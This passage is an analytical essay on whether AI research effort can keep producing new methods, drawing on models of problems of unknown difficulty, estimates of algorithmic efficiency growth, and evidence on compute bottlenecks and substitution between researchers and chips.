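In the Jones equation, every extra hour of work yields a little more efficiency. The new method that a stalled field needs may not arrive so gradually. Cotton-Barratt (2014) presented simple models for problems whose difficulty is unknown in an Oxford lecture, *Prioritising under uncertainty*. The written version, the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, uses an economical fusion reactor and Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, as examples.

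Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, *D*, which is the total effort it takes to solve. Below *D* there is no solution, and at *D* there is a complete one. Since nobody knows the order of magnitude of *D*, he treats it as equally likely to fall in any tenfold band of a plausible range. If the range runs from *x* to *y*, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches *z* is:

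log(z/x) / log(y/x)

To apply this to an AI breakthrough, let *x* be the effort so far, and suppose *D* is equally likely to fall in any of six tenfold bands. The first band runs from *x* to 10*x*, and the last ends at a million times *x*. Each tenfold rise in cumulative effort then adds one-sixth to the probability of the breakthrough. The choice of six bands is only an illustration.

Cumulative effort after five years is 243 times today's if yearly effort keeps tripling, and 6.5 times today's if yearly effort levels off. These are the same multiples as in the Jones case with λ = β = 1, where efficiency rises in proportion to accumulated effort. The base-10 logarithm of 243 is 2.39, and dividing that by six gives a 40 per cent chance of success. The logarithm of 6.5 is 0.81, which gives 14 per cent. So 37 times as much cumulative effort makes success less than three times as likely.

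The next table shows how far these answers depend on the assumed range.

| Yearly effort over the next five years | Cumulative effort, relative to today | Chance with 3 bands | Chance with 6 bands | Chance with 12 bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples each year | 243 | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Doubles each year | 50 | 57% | 28% | 14% |
| Grows 5% a year | 7.2 | 29% | 14% | 7% |
| Stays level | 6.5 | 27% | 14% | 7% |

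Going from three bands to twelve divides every chance by four. The ratios between rows hardly change, and tripling effort is always about 2.9 times as likely to succeed as level effort. The model is therefore more useful for comparing levels of effort than for predicting a date.

Cotton-Barratt's loose test for whether a problem belongs in the model is that no tenfold band should hold more than about 30 per cent of the probability. A range of three equal bands just fails, because each holds a third. The narrowest flat range that passes is three and a third bands wide, and it gives 72 per cent with tripling effort and 24 per cent with level effort.

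Changing the lower end of the range can matter even more. Cotton-Barratt notes that people can often see that a solution is not close. If researchers could rule out the lowest of the six bands, the chance over five years would fall to 28 per cent with tripling. With level effort it would fall to zero, because 6.5 times today's total doesn't reach the second band. The figures also assume that a solution exists within the range. If there is one chance in four that it doesn't, the 40 per cent chance falls to 30 per cent.

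Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, in which a problem still unsolved after total effort *z* has a chance of (*z*/*y*)^α of remaining unsolved when effort reaches *y*. With α at 0.079, a tenfold rise in effort again has a one-in-six chance of solving the problem, and the five-year chances are 35 and 14 per cent, close to those for six bands. With α at 1, the five-year chances are over 99 per cent and 85 per cent.

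An α of 1 turns the formula into Lindy's Law, with effort in place of years. Scott Alexander applied that law to the age of the transformer and got an even chance of an equally large advance within nine years. The law gives an even chance within seven and a half months if it is applied instead to cumulative effort that triples every year. It gives no reason to prefer either measure. Cotton-Barratt doubts that anyone could work out α from first principles and suggests estimating it from a broad class of problems that people have solved. Until someone does that for AI, precise odds from Lindy's Law don't deserve much weight.

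This model counts only work aimed at the discovery as effort. Nobody outside the labs knows what share of their research goes to untried methods, but the share affects the result only if it changes, because the formula uses only the ratio of future totals to past ones. If scaling stopped working and total effort levelled off, the labs might put ten times as much of it into the search for new methods, provided that the search now gets no more than a tenth of the total. Cumulative effort on the search would then rise 56-fold in five years, and with six bands the chance of success would be 29 per cent, about twice what it would be without the shift. This favours Alexander's view. He thinks labs avoid new paradigms only while scaling works, so they would have a large reserve of effort to redirect when it stops.

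### From one discovery to a whole field

Most fields have many open problems at once. Cotton-Barratt imagines a field whose problems fall into several bands of difficulty, each ten times as hard as the last. He assumes that each band has about the same number of problems and that a problem's difficulty is unrelated to its value. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each band takes about ten times as much effort as the last and brings about the same benefit, so total benefit rises with the logarithm of total effort. He gets roughly the same result when researchers pick the problems with the best ratio of benefit to difficulty, and when they work on everything in parallel. He excludes fields in which one discovery is far more valuable than the next, and recommends the single-problem model for them.

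With logarithmic returns, output grows linearly when effort grows exponentially. Cotton-Barratt later found that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reached the same law in 1978. Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially, and inferred that returns must be logarithmic. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show a similar pattern.

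A steady supply of discoveries can still make efficiency grow exponentially if each one multiplies efficiency by a similar factor. In that case the law agrees with the Jones equation. When λ is 1, the equation makes *A* roughly proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β, so the logarithm of efficiency rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of cumulative effort.

Alexander claims that the growing difficulty of discoveries and the growing number of researchers roughly cancel. This requires something like logarithmic returns, under which the two effects cancel as long as effort grows by the same percentage every year. In the example with six bands, each year of tripling effort adds about eight percentage points to the chance of success. If effort levels off, the first year adds 5.4 points and the fifth only 1.3. Alexander is also right to base his hope of an early advance on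 how fast the number of researchers has grown, since a large but stable number would not shorten the interval between advances, but his argument loses its force if that growth slows.

Returns may be better than logarithmic when a field is new. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. The first-rate group grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields and with its square root in young ones, so a hundredfold increase in contributors to a young field would bring ten times as many first-rate people. This would help the labs if the search for a successor to today's methods is still a young field, which is unclear. Cotton-Barratt also doubts that the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress.

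### One large lab or several

The equations so far don't include where researchers work, so ten labs of 1,000 researchers count the same as one lab of 10,000. In practice, how researchers divide the work affects how much of it they duplicate.

If ten teams each have a 5 per cent chance of finding a new method, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. If all ten pursue the same idea in the same way, they succeed or fail together, so the chance is only 5 per cent for the same budget. Ten independent teams are therefore eight times as likely to succeed as one, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.9 in the Jones equation, while ten identical teams are no more likely to succeed than one, which corresponds to a λ of zero.

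Real teams usually fall somewhere between, because they share assumptions. Ten teams might try different ideas that all depend on the transformer remaining the right foundation. Suppose that assumption has a 50 per cent chance of being right and, if it is, each team has an independent 10 per cent chance of success. Each team then has a 5 per cent chance overall, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 33 per cent. If the assumption instead has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and each team would then have a 50 per cent chance of success, each team's overall chance is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 10 per cent.

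The number of companies is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent attempts. Sutskever was describing an industry with many competing companies when he complained that everyone began to do the same thing. Managers have reasons to copy one another, since a lab that tries the same failed idea as its rivals does not fall behind them, while a lab that tries a different idea may lose customers before the idea succeeds. And a single large lab can pay ten teams to pursue ten different ideas if its managers choose.

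A large lab can also pool its compute. Some ideas can be judged only by a big trial, which might need 1,000 chips for a month. Ten labs with 100 chips each would take ten months to finish one trial apiece, assuming the trials can run on so few chips. One lab with all 1,000 chips would finish a trial every month. If each trial independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, both arrangements have a 40 per cent chance of at least one success after ten months. But after five months the single lab has a 23 per cent chance of having succeeded, while the ten small labs have no results.

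The single lab can also learn from each failure before the next trial. If every failure raised the next trial's chance by one percentage point, the tenth would have a 14 per cent chance and the overall chance would reach 63 per cent. Ten labs that keep their results secret would miss this gain and might also repeat each other's failures. If five of their ten trials repeated the other five, their overall chance would drop from 40 to 23 per cent.

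A large lab can do better than ten small ones if its teams share what they learn and still try different things. Its managers have a reason to spread their effort because, with logarithmic returns, a unit of effort does most good where the least work has been done. Suppose a lab has put 1,000 units of effort into its main approach and 10 into a neglected one, and each could have needed anything from one unit to a million. Another 90 units would give the main approach about a 1.2 per cent chance of success. The same 90 units would take the neglected approach from 10 to 100, one of the five tenfold ranges left before a million, and give it a 20 per cent chance. Even if there were only a one in ten chance that the neglected approach could work at all, the extra effort would have a 2 per cent chance of success, still more than for the main approach. For problems whose value people know but whose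 difficulty they don't, Cotton-Barratt conjectures that the best policy is to work on all of them at once, in proportion to their value.

This argument fails if each approach needs a large minimum investment. In Cotton-Barratt's example, one part of a problem is of unknown difficulty and another predictably takes 1,000 units, so no total below 1,000 can solve it. A new AI method may be like this if it has to be tested in a big training run, and then spending 90 units on a neglected approach would achieve nothing. Sutskever thinks proving an idea no longer takes so much compute. If a convincing test costs a thousandth of a frontier lab's research budget, the lab can afford to test hundreds of unlikely ideas, and a company with a tenth of that budget can still test dozens. If a test costs a tenth of the lab's budget, the lab can test ten ideas at most, and the smaller company would have to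 spend its whole budget on one.

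## Time-series estimates of the return to AI research

In the Jones equation, the return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, provided both grow steadily. Published estimates for AI fall on both sides of 1. The data are limited, and reasonable changes to the inputs produce estimates from below 0.5 to above 3.

### How the calculation reaches 1

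Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors set out the method in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The growth of research effort is the hard part, because researchers, experimental compute and AI agents have no common unit. They average the growth rates of the three inputs, weighting each by its share of research spending:

g_R = S_L · g_L + S_E · g_E + S_K · g_K

Here *L* is human researchers, *E* is experimental compute, *K* is the compute that runs AI systems on research tasks, and each *S* is an input's share of spending. These shares make good weights if labs spend their money well. Such a lab would move a dollar from chips to salaries if that produced more research. Once no such move helps, a one per cent increase in an input that takes 30 per cent of spending raises research effort by 0.3 per cent. If managers misjudge what they need, the weights reflect what they believe each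 input contributes rather than what it actually contributes.

Another method estimates growth in research inputs by subtracting the growth in their prices from the growth in total research spending. Nobody has the price index this requires for AI research, where computing is getting cheaper while wages are not falling. A rough estimate is possible for OpenAI, whose projected spending on research and development compute in 2025 was about 1.8 times that of 2024. If each dollar also bought 30 per cent more computing, the quantity of computing grew about 2.3-fold. This estimate covers one company and leaves out salaries, but it is lower than the growth Cunningham and his co-authors assume.

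The estimate uses a 2024 study's figure of a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, so the growth rate g_A is ln 3, or about 1.10. Estimates of staff growth at frontier labs range from twofold to threefold a year, and the calculation uses threefold. It also rounds growth in the world's stock of AI chips from about 3.3-fold a year to threefold. It omits AI agents because no lab publishes what it spends on them. Since staff and chips both triple, their combined growth rate is ln 3 however they are weighted, and the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

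Some of these choices matter fairly little. If staff only doubled each year and salaries took a third of spending, the return would be 1.14. The mismatch in dates is a bigger concern, since the efficiency figure covers 2012 to 2023 and the staff figures begin in 2022. If effort only doubled each year over the earlier period, the return would be 1.6.

Leaving agents out of the data now matters too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so agents had at most 1 per cent at the start, and omitting them from older data did little harm. But if they averaged 5 per cent of research spending over those six months while their use grew 100-fold, and people and experimental compute kept tripling yearly, effort would have grown at a rate of 4.5-fold a year. If efficiency still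 only tripled yearly, the return would be 0.73.

### How fast efficiency grows

The threefold figure and the eight-month halving time both come from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language models and estimated how much less compute later ones needed to predict text equally well. The study covers only pretraining. With updated data, the 95 per cent interval for the yearly gain runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

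Later studies mostly give higher numbers. Anson Ho collected them in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. One approach is to fix a level of capability, find the models that reached it at successive dates, and measure how fast the compute they needed fell. Aaron Scher used this approach in a 2025 analysis and got a median of 16-fold a year. The method is very noisy, because few models have the same capability and their training compute is often a guess. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone gives an improvement of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year.

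A 2025 study by Ho and other colleagues combined scores from many benchmarks. Its main method gave an estimate of sixfold, a simpler regression gave 20-fold, and direct comparison of models gave tenfold. Ho's best guess for 2026 is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold, though he admits that this guess might change from day to day.

The threefold and tenfold estimates differ partly because they count different things. The tenfold estimate is meant to include post-training, the stage that produced reasoning models, while the 2024 study excludes it. Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress if labs train towards them, though Ho thinks this calls for only a small correction. Even similar estimates can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates with halving times of 6, 7½ and 8 months. Two are for the compute needed to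 train a model, and the third is for the compute needed to run one. According to the post, the third mostly reflects distillation, in which a lab trains a small model on the outputs of a large one.

The table gives the return, ln(efficiency growth) ÷ ln(effort growth), for a range of values.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return if effort doubles yearly | Return if effort triples yearly | Return if effort grows 4.5-fold yearly |
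|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 3-fold | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 6-fold | 2.58 | 1.63 | 1.19 |
| 10-fold | 3.32 | 2.10 | 1.53 |
| 20-fold | 4.32 | 2.73 | 1.99 |
| 50-fold | 5.64 | 3.56 | 2.60 |

Epoch AI expects the move from threefold to tenfold to raise the return several-fold. But with effort unchanged, the formula raises it by a factor of only 2.1, because it uses logarithms and log 10 is about 2.1 times log 3.

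For anyone wondering what happens when budgets stop growing, the dispute over three or ten matters less than the table suggests. If growth has been steady and effort then levels off, the Jones equation gives the next *t* years

ln(1 + λ · g_R · t) / (λ · g_R)

years' worth of progress at the old pace. The growth rate of efficiency has dropped out. If effort had been tripling and there is no duplication (λ = 1), five years of level effort bring 1.7 years' worth of progress, whether the old pace was threefold or tenfold. With heavy duplication (λ = 0.25) they bring 3.1 years' worth. Likewise, a lasting doubling of effort eventually brings results forward by about seven and a half months in every case. A higher return makes the extra efficiency larger, but the field was already gaining efficiency faster. So the growth rate of effort and the amount of duplication deserve more attention here than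 the headline return.

### Gains that came from bigger training runs

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson read the evidence more optimistically in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months, or quadruples each year. That figure is midway between an eight-month estimate for training, which leaves out post-training, and a roughly four-month estimate for the cost of running models, which also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They measured effort by the number of human researchers and found that efficiency had probably grown faster than effort. If so, the return is above 1, and in their model fully automated research would keep accelerating on fixed hardware.

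With output growing fourfold a year, the return is 2 if effort doubles annually and 1.26 if it triples. The number of researchers may be too narrow a measure of effort, since experimental compute has also grown. If compute grew faster than the number of researchers, the true return is lower than an estimate based on headcount.

Ho's main criticism of essentially all such models is that they attribute efficiency gains entirely to research effort, when some of those gains come from using more compute in training. Some methods save a larger proportion of compute in big training runs than in small ones. Because labs have been making their runs bigger, measured efficiency can rise even in a year when nobody invents anything. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of experiments at MIT, attributes most of the past decade's pretraining gains to methods of this kind.

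The correction could be large. If half of the growth rate came from bigger runs, a fourfold yearly gain would include only a twofold gain from research. Eth and Davidson's estimate would then fall from 1.26 to 0.63, and that of Cunningham and his co-authors from 1 to 0.5. Nobody knows the right fraction. Ho calls the evidence for a compute bottleneck shaky, partly because it relies on extrapolating small experiments over five orders of magnitude.

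### Better data counted as better algorithms

A tenfold yearly gain is also hard to reconcile with how the models have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would imply about a million-fold improvement. DeepSeek-V3 does have a different design, but Ho points out that the two models' algorithms don't differ enough to make a gain that large easy to believe.

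Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks data is most of the missing explanation. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he objects to calling all progress that doesn't come from compute "algorithmic". His best example is that Alibaba's open model Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older open model Llama 2, even though their architectures and training set-ups are nearly the same. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, with little filtering for quality. Qwen3's developers gave it vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the abilities that benchmarks measure.

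Labs pay heavily for such material. Millidge put the yearly revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from big labs. Labs buy questions and worked answers from doctors and people with PhDs, along with replicas of websites in which models practise tasks. Millidge concedes that his case rests on experience rather than detailed evidence, and that reinforcement learning was a real algorithmic advance, though one that depended on data. He proposed testing his case by training an old and a new model design on both old and new data, with compute fixed, to see whether the new design or the new data helps more.

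*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a small experiment of this kind. The experimenters took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models using combinations of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, 10^19 operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold compared with the oldest data, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold compared with the oldest recipe.

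This supports Millidge, at least for small models and the abilities the benchmarks test. But the gains from recipe and data are less separate than the two numbers make them look. If they were independent savings in compute, they would multiply to about 44-fold over six years, but the measured joint gain was about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The write-up calls the gains mostly independent because separate effects of recipe and data explained 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores, but independent effects on scores don't imply independent savings in compute.

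Larger models may also benefit less from careful filtering, since they have room to learn from mediocre text. Many changes to model design are useful because they make large training runs possible, a benefit that could not show up in runs this small. For these reasons, 1.57-fold is probably too low for the frontier. Combined with effort that tripled yearly, it would give a return of 0.41.

Cunningham and his co-authors count researchers, experimental compute and agents as research effort, and treat data separately. The return therefore includes gains from better data in its numerator but leaves the money spent on data out of its denominator. Including that spending might change the return little, because Millidge thinks it plausible that data spending has grown three- to fourfold a year, as fast as compute spending. The return could still be 1, but part of it would then be the return on paying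 experts to write training material.

A rich lab can buy that kind of progress fairly dependably, which helps explain how large budgets have produced steady gains. Those gains are weaker evidence that the same budgets will produce a new method. Millidge lengthened his own forecasts slightly because models still need so much tailored material, which he takes as a sign that they lack the central learning ability of a true general intelligence. Filtering also has limits, since most of the text collections in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, and a lab can select from a fixed archive only so many times.

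Distillation, in which a model learns from a larger one, raises a related problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities for about 3 per cent of its training compute. This appears to be a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only because the count omits the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI notes that a lab can't use distillation to exceed the capabilities of the models it learns from. The method therefore helps labs that are behind to catch up much more than it helps leading labs make discoveries.

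### Evidence from other fields

Other fields have longer records, and the best-known study of them is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. The 18-fold rise in chip researchers from 1971 to 2014 comes from this study. Because chip density kept doubling at the same pace, research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its 1971 level, halving roughly every ten years.

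The return in chips, as defined here, was high, although people often cite this as proof of poor returns. Density grew about 35 per cent a year and effort about 7 per cent, so the ratio is roughly 5. The chip industry could sustain its progress for decades because it needed only modest growth in effort each year. If AI research effort triples yearly, it rises 18-fold in about two years and eight months. The return in AI looks lower than in chips, and the growth in effort that has supported AI progress will be much harder to maintain.

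For the whole US economy, the same team's central estimate was 0.32. Erdil and colleagues refitted the data and got 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06. Their estimate assumes that extra research helps at all, which the data barely support. One likely reason for this weak support is that nobody knows which research to count. Bloom and his co-authors wanted to include the falling price of light, but left it out because they could not assemble a single series for the relevant research, which spanned generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. AI poses the same difficulty, since its progress depends on universities, chip makers and open-source programmers as well as the labs.

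Software fields are closer to AI. Erdil and colleagues had the best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how many trial changes they test each day. Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency, inferred from its playing strength, grew 55 per cent a year, while the number of tests grew 23 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 2.4. Fitting the full Jones equation, which doesn't require steady growth, gives only 0.83.

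The estimates for four other fields combine loose starting assumptions about the exponents with little more than an average rate of progress and a count of people publishing papers. The range for Stockfish below is approximate and calculated from the estimate's standard error of 0.15.

| Field | Estimated return | 90 per cent range | Return from simple division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 2.4 |
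| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

These numbers make a return near 1 for AI plausible, since four of the five ranges include 1, but they don't narrow it much. Stockfish also shows that simple division can badly overstate the return. With a return of 0.83 and the number of tests growing at 23 per cent a year, its efficiency could keep growing at only about 19 per cent a year, but it had been improving faster than that. If the AI estimate of 1 were too high by the same factor, the true return would be about a third. AI's record has been smoother, which makes so large an error less likely, but nobody has checked by fitting the full equation to good data from the labs.

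Progress may also attract research effort, in which case a close correlation between the two overstates how much progress the effort caused. Developers might test more ideas when a project looks promising, and Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this. The problem is probably worse in AI, where investors have put in more money because the models kept improving.

### What the averages hide

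In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge board positions, and the program's efficiency jumped. This is the closest thing to a breakthrough in any of these series, and the equation did not predict it. Erdil and colleagues allowed for sudden jumps in their model and deliberately included 2020 in the data they used to fit it, because fitting it only to earlier years would have produced a model with hardly any jumps. Even so, their simulations seldom produced a jump as large as the one in 2020.

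Estimates for AI face the same limit. Early reasoning models were about ten times as efficient as their predecessors on difficult science and mathematics benchmarks. That is one ordinary year of progress at the pace Ho favours, or about two at the threefold pace, so even a discovery of this size hardly stands out in a yearly average. The measure also fails in the most important cases, where the old method could never have reached the capability and so has no efficiency to compare with.

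To gauge how quickly AI might improve after a change of paradigm, Forethought looked beyond AI. A study of algorithms for all kinds of computing problems found that, over several decades, about a quarter of algorithm families had an average doubling time for efficiency of less than a year. Another quarter took one to three years to double, and close to half hardly improved at all. So even if the labs find a successor to today's methods, it might not improve at the same rate.

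These estimates also don't measure whether concentrating the effort helps. Each is one growth rate for the field divided by another, and several are based on the assumption that every lab has equally good methods at any given date. Ho made this assumption in one of his own models and concedes that it could have made his growth rate as much as nine times too high. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also combines staff growth at individual frontier labs with chip growth for the whole world.

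Suppose the labs' effort triples in a year while the field's only doubles, because some of the labs' new researchers came from universities. A threefold gain in efficiency then gives a return of 1 when measured against the labs' effort and 1.6 when measured against the field's. Neither figure measures how much progress those researchers would have made had they stayed at universities. Estimating that would require separate records of effort and efficiency for each lab, which the labs don't publish.

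## Whether new ideas keep coming when compute growth slows

The inference depends on new ideas being able to replace scaling, which they can if better methods save compute in training runs of every size. But if the best methods pay off only in very large runs, or if researchers need such runs to find them, a shortage of compute will hold back new ideas too. The risk is greatest if scaling stops because money, electricity or chips run short.

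### Gains that appear only in large runs

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that pretraining became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer one at a time with older or simpler versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer, which adjusts the network during training, and the method of encoding word order. Each modern component reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying these gains, along with the gain from switching to the transformer, gives 21.7-fold, but the measured gain from all the changes together was only 7.9-fold.

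The team then tested whether the gains grow with compute. They trained transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and compared them with a range of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the earlier design, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. With training compute *C*, the part of the loss above its theoretical floor fell in proportion to *C*^−0.093 for the transformer and *C*^−0.067 for the LSTM. Although the exponents differ only slightly, every tenfold increase in compute more than doubles the transformer's advantage, measured by how many times as much compute the LSTM needs to reach the same loss. That ratio was 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one. Extending the fitted lines to the largest training budgets of 2017 gives a ratio of 77.

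A change in how labs divide compute between model size and data also helped more at larger scales. Under a 2020 recipe from OpenAI researchers, a lab with ten times the compute would build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow about equally. The two recipes perform about the same in training runs near 10^20 operations, but the newer one does better in bigger runs.

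At the size of 2023 models, about 10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the transformer, 3.7-fold to the Chinchilla recipe and 2.6-fold to everything else they counted. The total gain is about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla recipe, the two methods that depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of it in logarithmic terms. For runs of 10^16 operations, the total gain over the same period may be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year.

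The totals are very uncertain because they come from extending the fitted lines from roughly 10^17 operations to 10^22. Even with the loss at 10^16 operations held at its measured value, the total would be 485 if the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller, and 35,860 if it were 25 per cent larger. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might also narrow the gap. The transformer and the Chinchilla recipe still made up most of the gain in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

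Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of ideas therefore came from one breakthrough, the transformer, which became more valuable as compute budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, with compute growing at its historical rate, a modern transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year even if nobody improves either design. This partly supports the case for the labs, since a single discovery can supply years of gains, but those gains came because the labs kept buying more compute.

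The experiments leave out reinforcement learning and the reasoning models that came from it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the benefit of these methods probably depends on scale too. A model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. But nobody has measured how this benefit changes with compute, the way Gundlach's team did for pretraining. Much of the value of reinforcement learning may come from helping models handle unfamiliar tasks, which has no agreed measure.

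### Can small trials find the next method?

Sutskever thinks researchers now have roughly enough compute to prove an idea. The transformer partly supports his view. It was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in tiny runs, so a small trial would have shown that it was better, though not how much better it would be in larger runs. The Chinchilla recipe fits his view less well, because a comparison near 10^20 operations would have shown almost no difference.

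Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that a method may do worse than its rival in small runs but better in large ones. A lab that tested it only at small scale would reject it. Labs could guard against this by running each trial at several sizes and comparing how quickly each method improves with scale, but the largest trial would still have to be big enough to show the trend.

Forethought points out that growing compute can make discovery easier as well as more rewarding. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin, so it would take little insight to notice the improvement. This favours labs with large budgets, though it also suggests that several of them would make the same discovery at about the same time. If compute stops growing, researchers lose this help and have to recognise good methods from smaller differences in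 performance.

### A limit set by compute

The usual model of AI progress has capability equal to *A* · *T*, where *T* is training compute, so better ideas can replace chips indefinitely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts this with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

The term min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of *A* and *T*. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms.

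If *T* then doubles to 200, a lab whose *A* is still 100 reaches 20,000, while one that has already raised *A* to 1,000 reaches 40,000. Ideas that seemed useless at the old scale become valuable once the chips arrive. A lab could therefore have good reason to do research it can't yet use, but it would have to wait to benefit and might be unable to check that the ideas work.

In this model, the value of new ideas depends on which input is scarcer. Sutskever complains that the world has more companies than ideas, which in the model's terms means that *A* is below *T* and new ideas would bring progress immediately. If he is right, labs would still have plenty of room to improve at first if compute froze. Real progress also does not follow the formula strictly, as the gains in small runs show.

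Another explanation for why the best methods of the past needed scale is that labs expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would use it well. They had little reason to look for ways to get more out of a fixed amount of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that under a long-term limit on compute, labs might develop algorithms that make ever better use of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change.

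Careful filtering of training text may be one such method, since Forethought cites work in which filtering stops being worthwhile once there is enough compute. A lab that could no longer enlarge its training runs would have reason to look for more such methods. We don't know how many there are, and we can't tell from the history of frontier labs, because none has had to work under a long freeze in compute.

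Past progress is therefore a poor guide to progress with fixed compute, and forecasts based on it could be too high or too low. Using figures from an earlier version of the MIT study, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled every seven months as compute grew, but would have doubled every 13 months if runs had been held at 10^18 operations. Almost all of the gain at that fixed size came from the transformer. The simplest forecast is that progress would slow if compute stopped growing, but a field with much larger runs than those of the 2010s might have much better methods left to find.

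### Can researchers replace chips?

A lab that can't get more chips can still hire more researchers if it has the money. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers and compute start out equally important, compute is fixed, and the number of researchers rises tenfold. In the standard formula, research effort rises 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58, but not at all if σ is zero, because then every experiment needs people and chips in fixed proportions.

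Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI labs can substitute compute for researchers, a measure called σ. They used annual data on headcount, pay, research compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a lab minimises its costs, a one per cent rise in pay relative to the price of compute should raise its ratio of research compute to staff by σ per cent. They estimated σ at 2.58 on this basis, which implies that researchers and compute are good substitutes.

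Their second version counts the near-frontier experiments a lab can run instead of its total research compute, because tests may have to grow with the models they inform. If a lab's research compute and its main training run both grow tenfold, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. With this measure, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

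The same history supports two answers about whether compute and researchers can replace each other. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs bought far more of it per employee, as they would if chips could replace people. But training runs grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and the labs kept paying for those experiments, as they would if people could not replace them.

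The data are not enough to show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 yearly observations (the periods listed for the four labs add up to 25), and nobody outside the labs knows their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that experiments and other work that year used about nine times as much compute as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would affect the estimates little if the true ratio was constant. But if it changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because assuming a constant ratio also makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

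The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. With a different method, Whitfill and Wu got 0.89, just below the value of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in all their checks.

The MIT results suggest that each version could be right for a different kind of work. A method that helps equally at every scale can be tested in small runs, and more careful researchers may need fewer runs. But a method whose advantage appears only near frontier scale needs large experiments, so if the next breakthrough is of this kind, spending on salaries will not make up for a shortage of compute.

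### Why compute growth might slow

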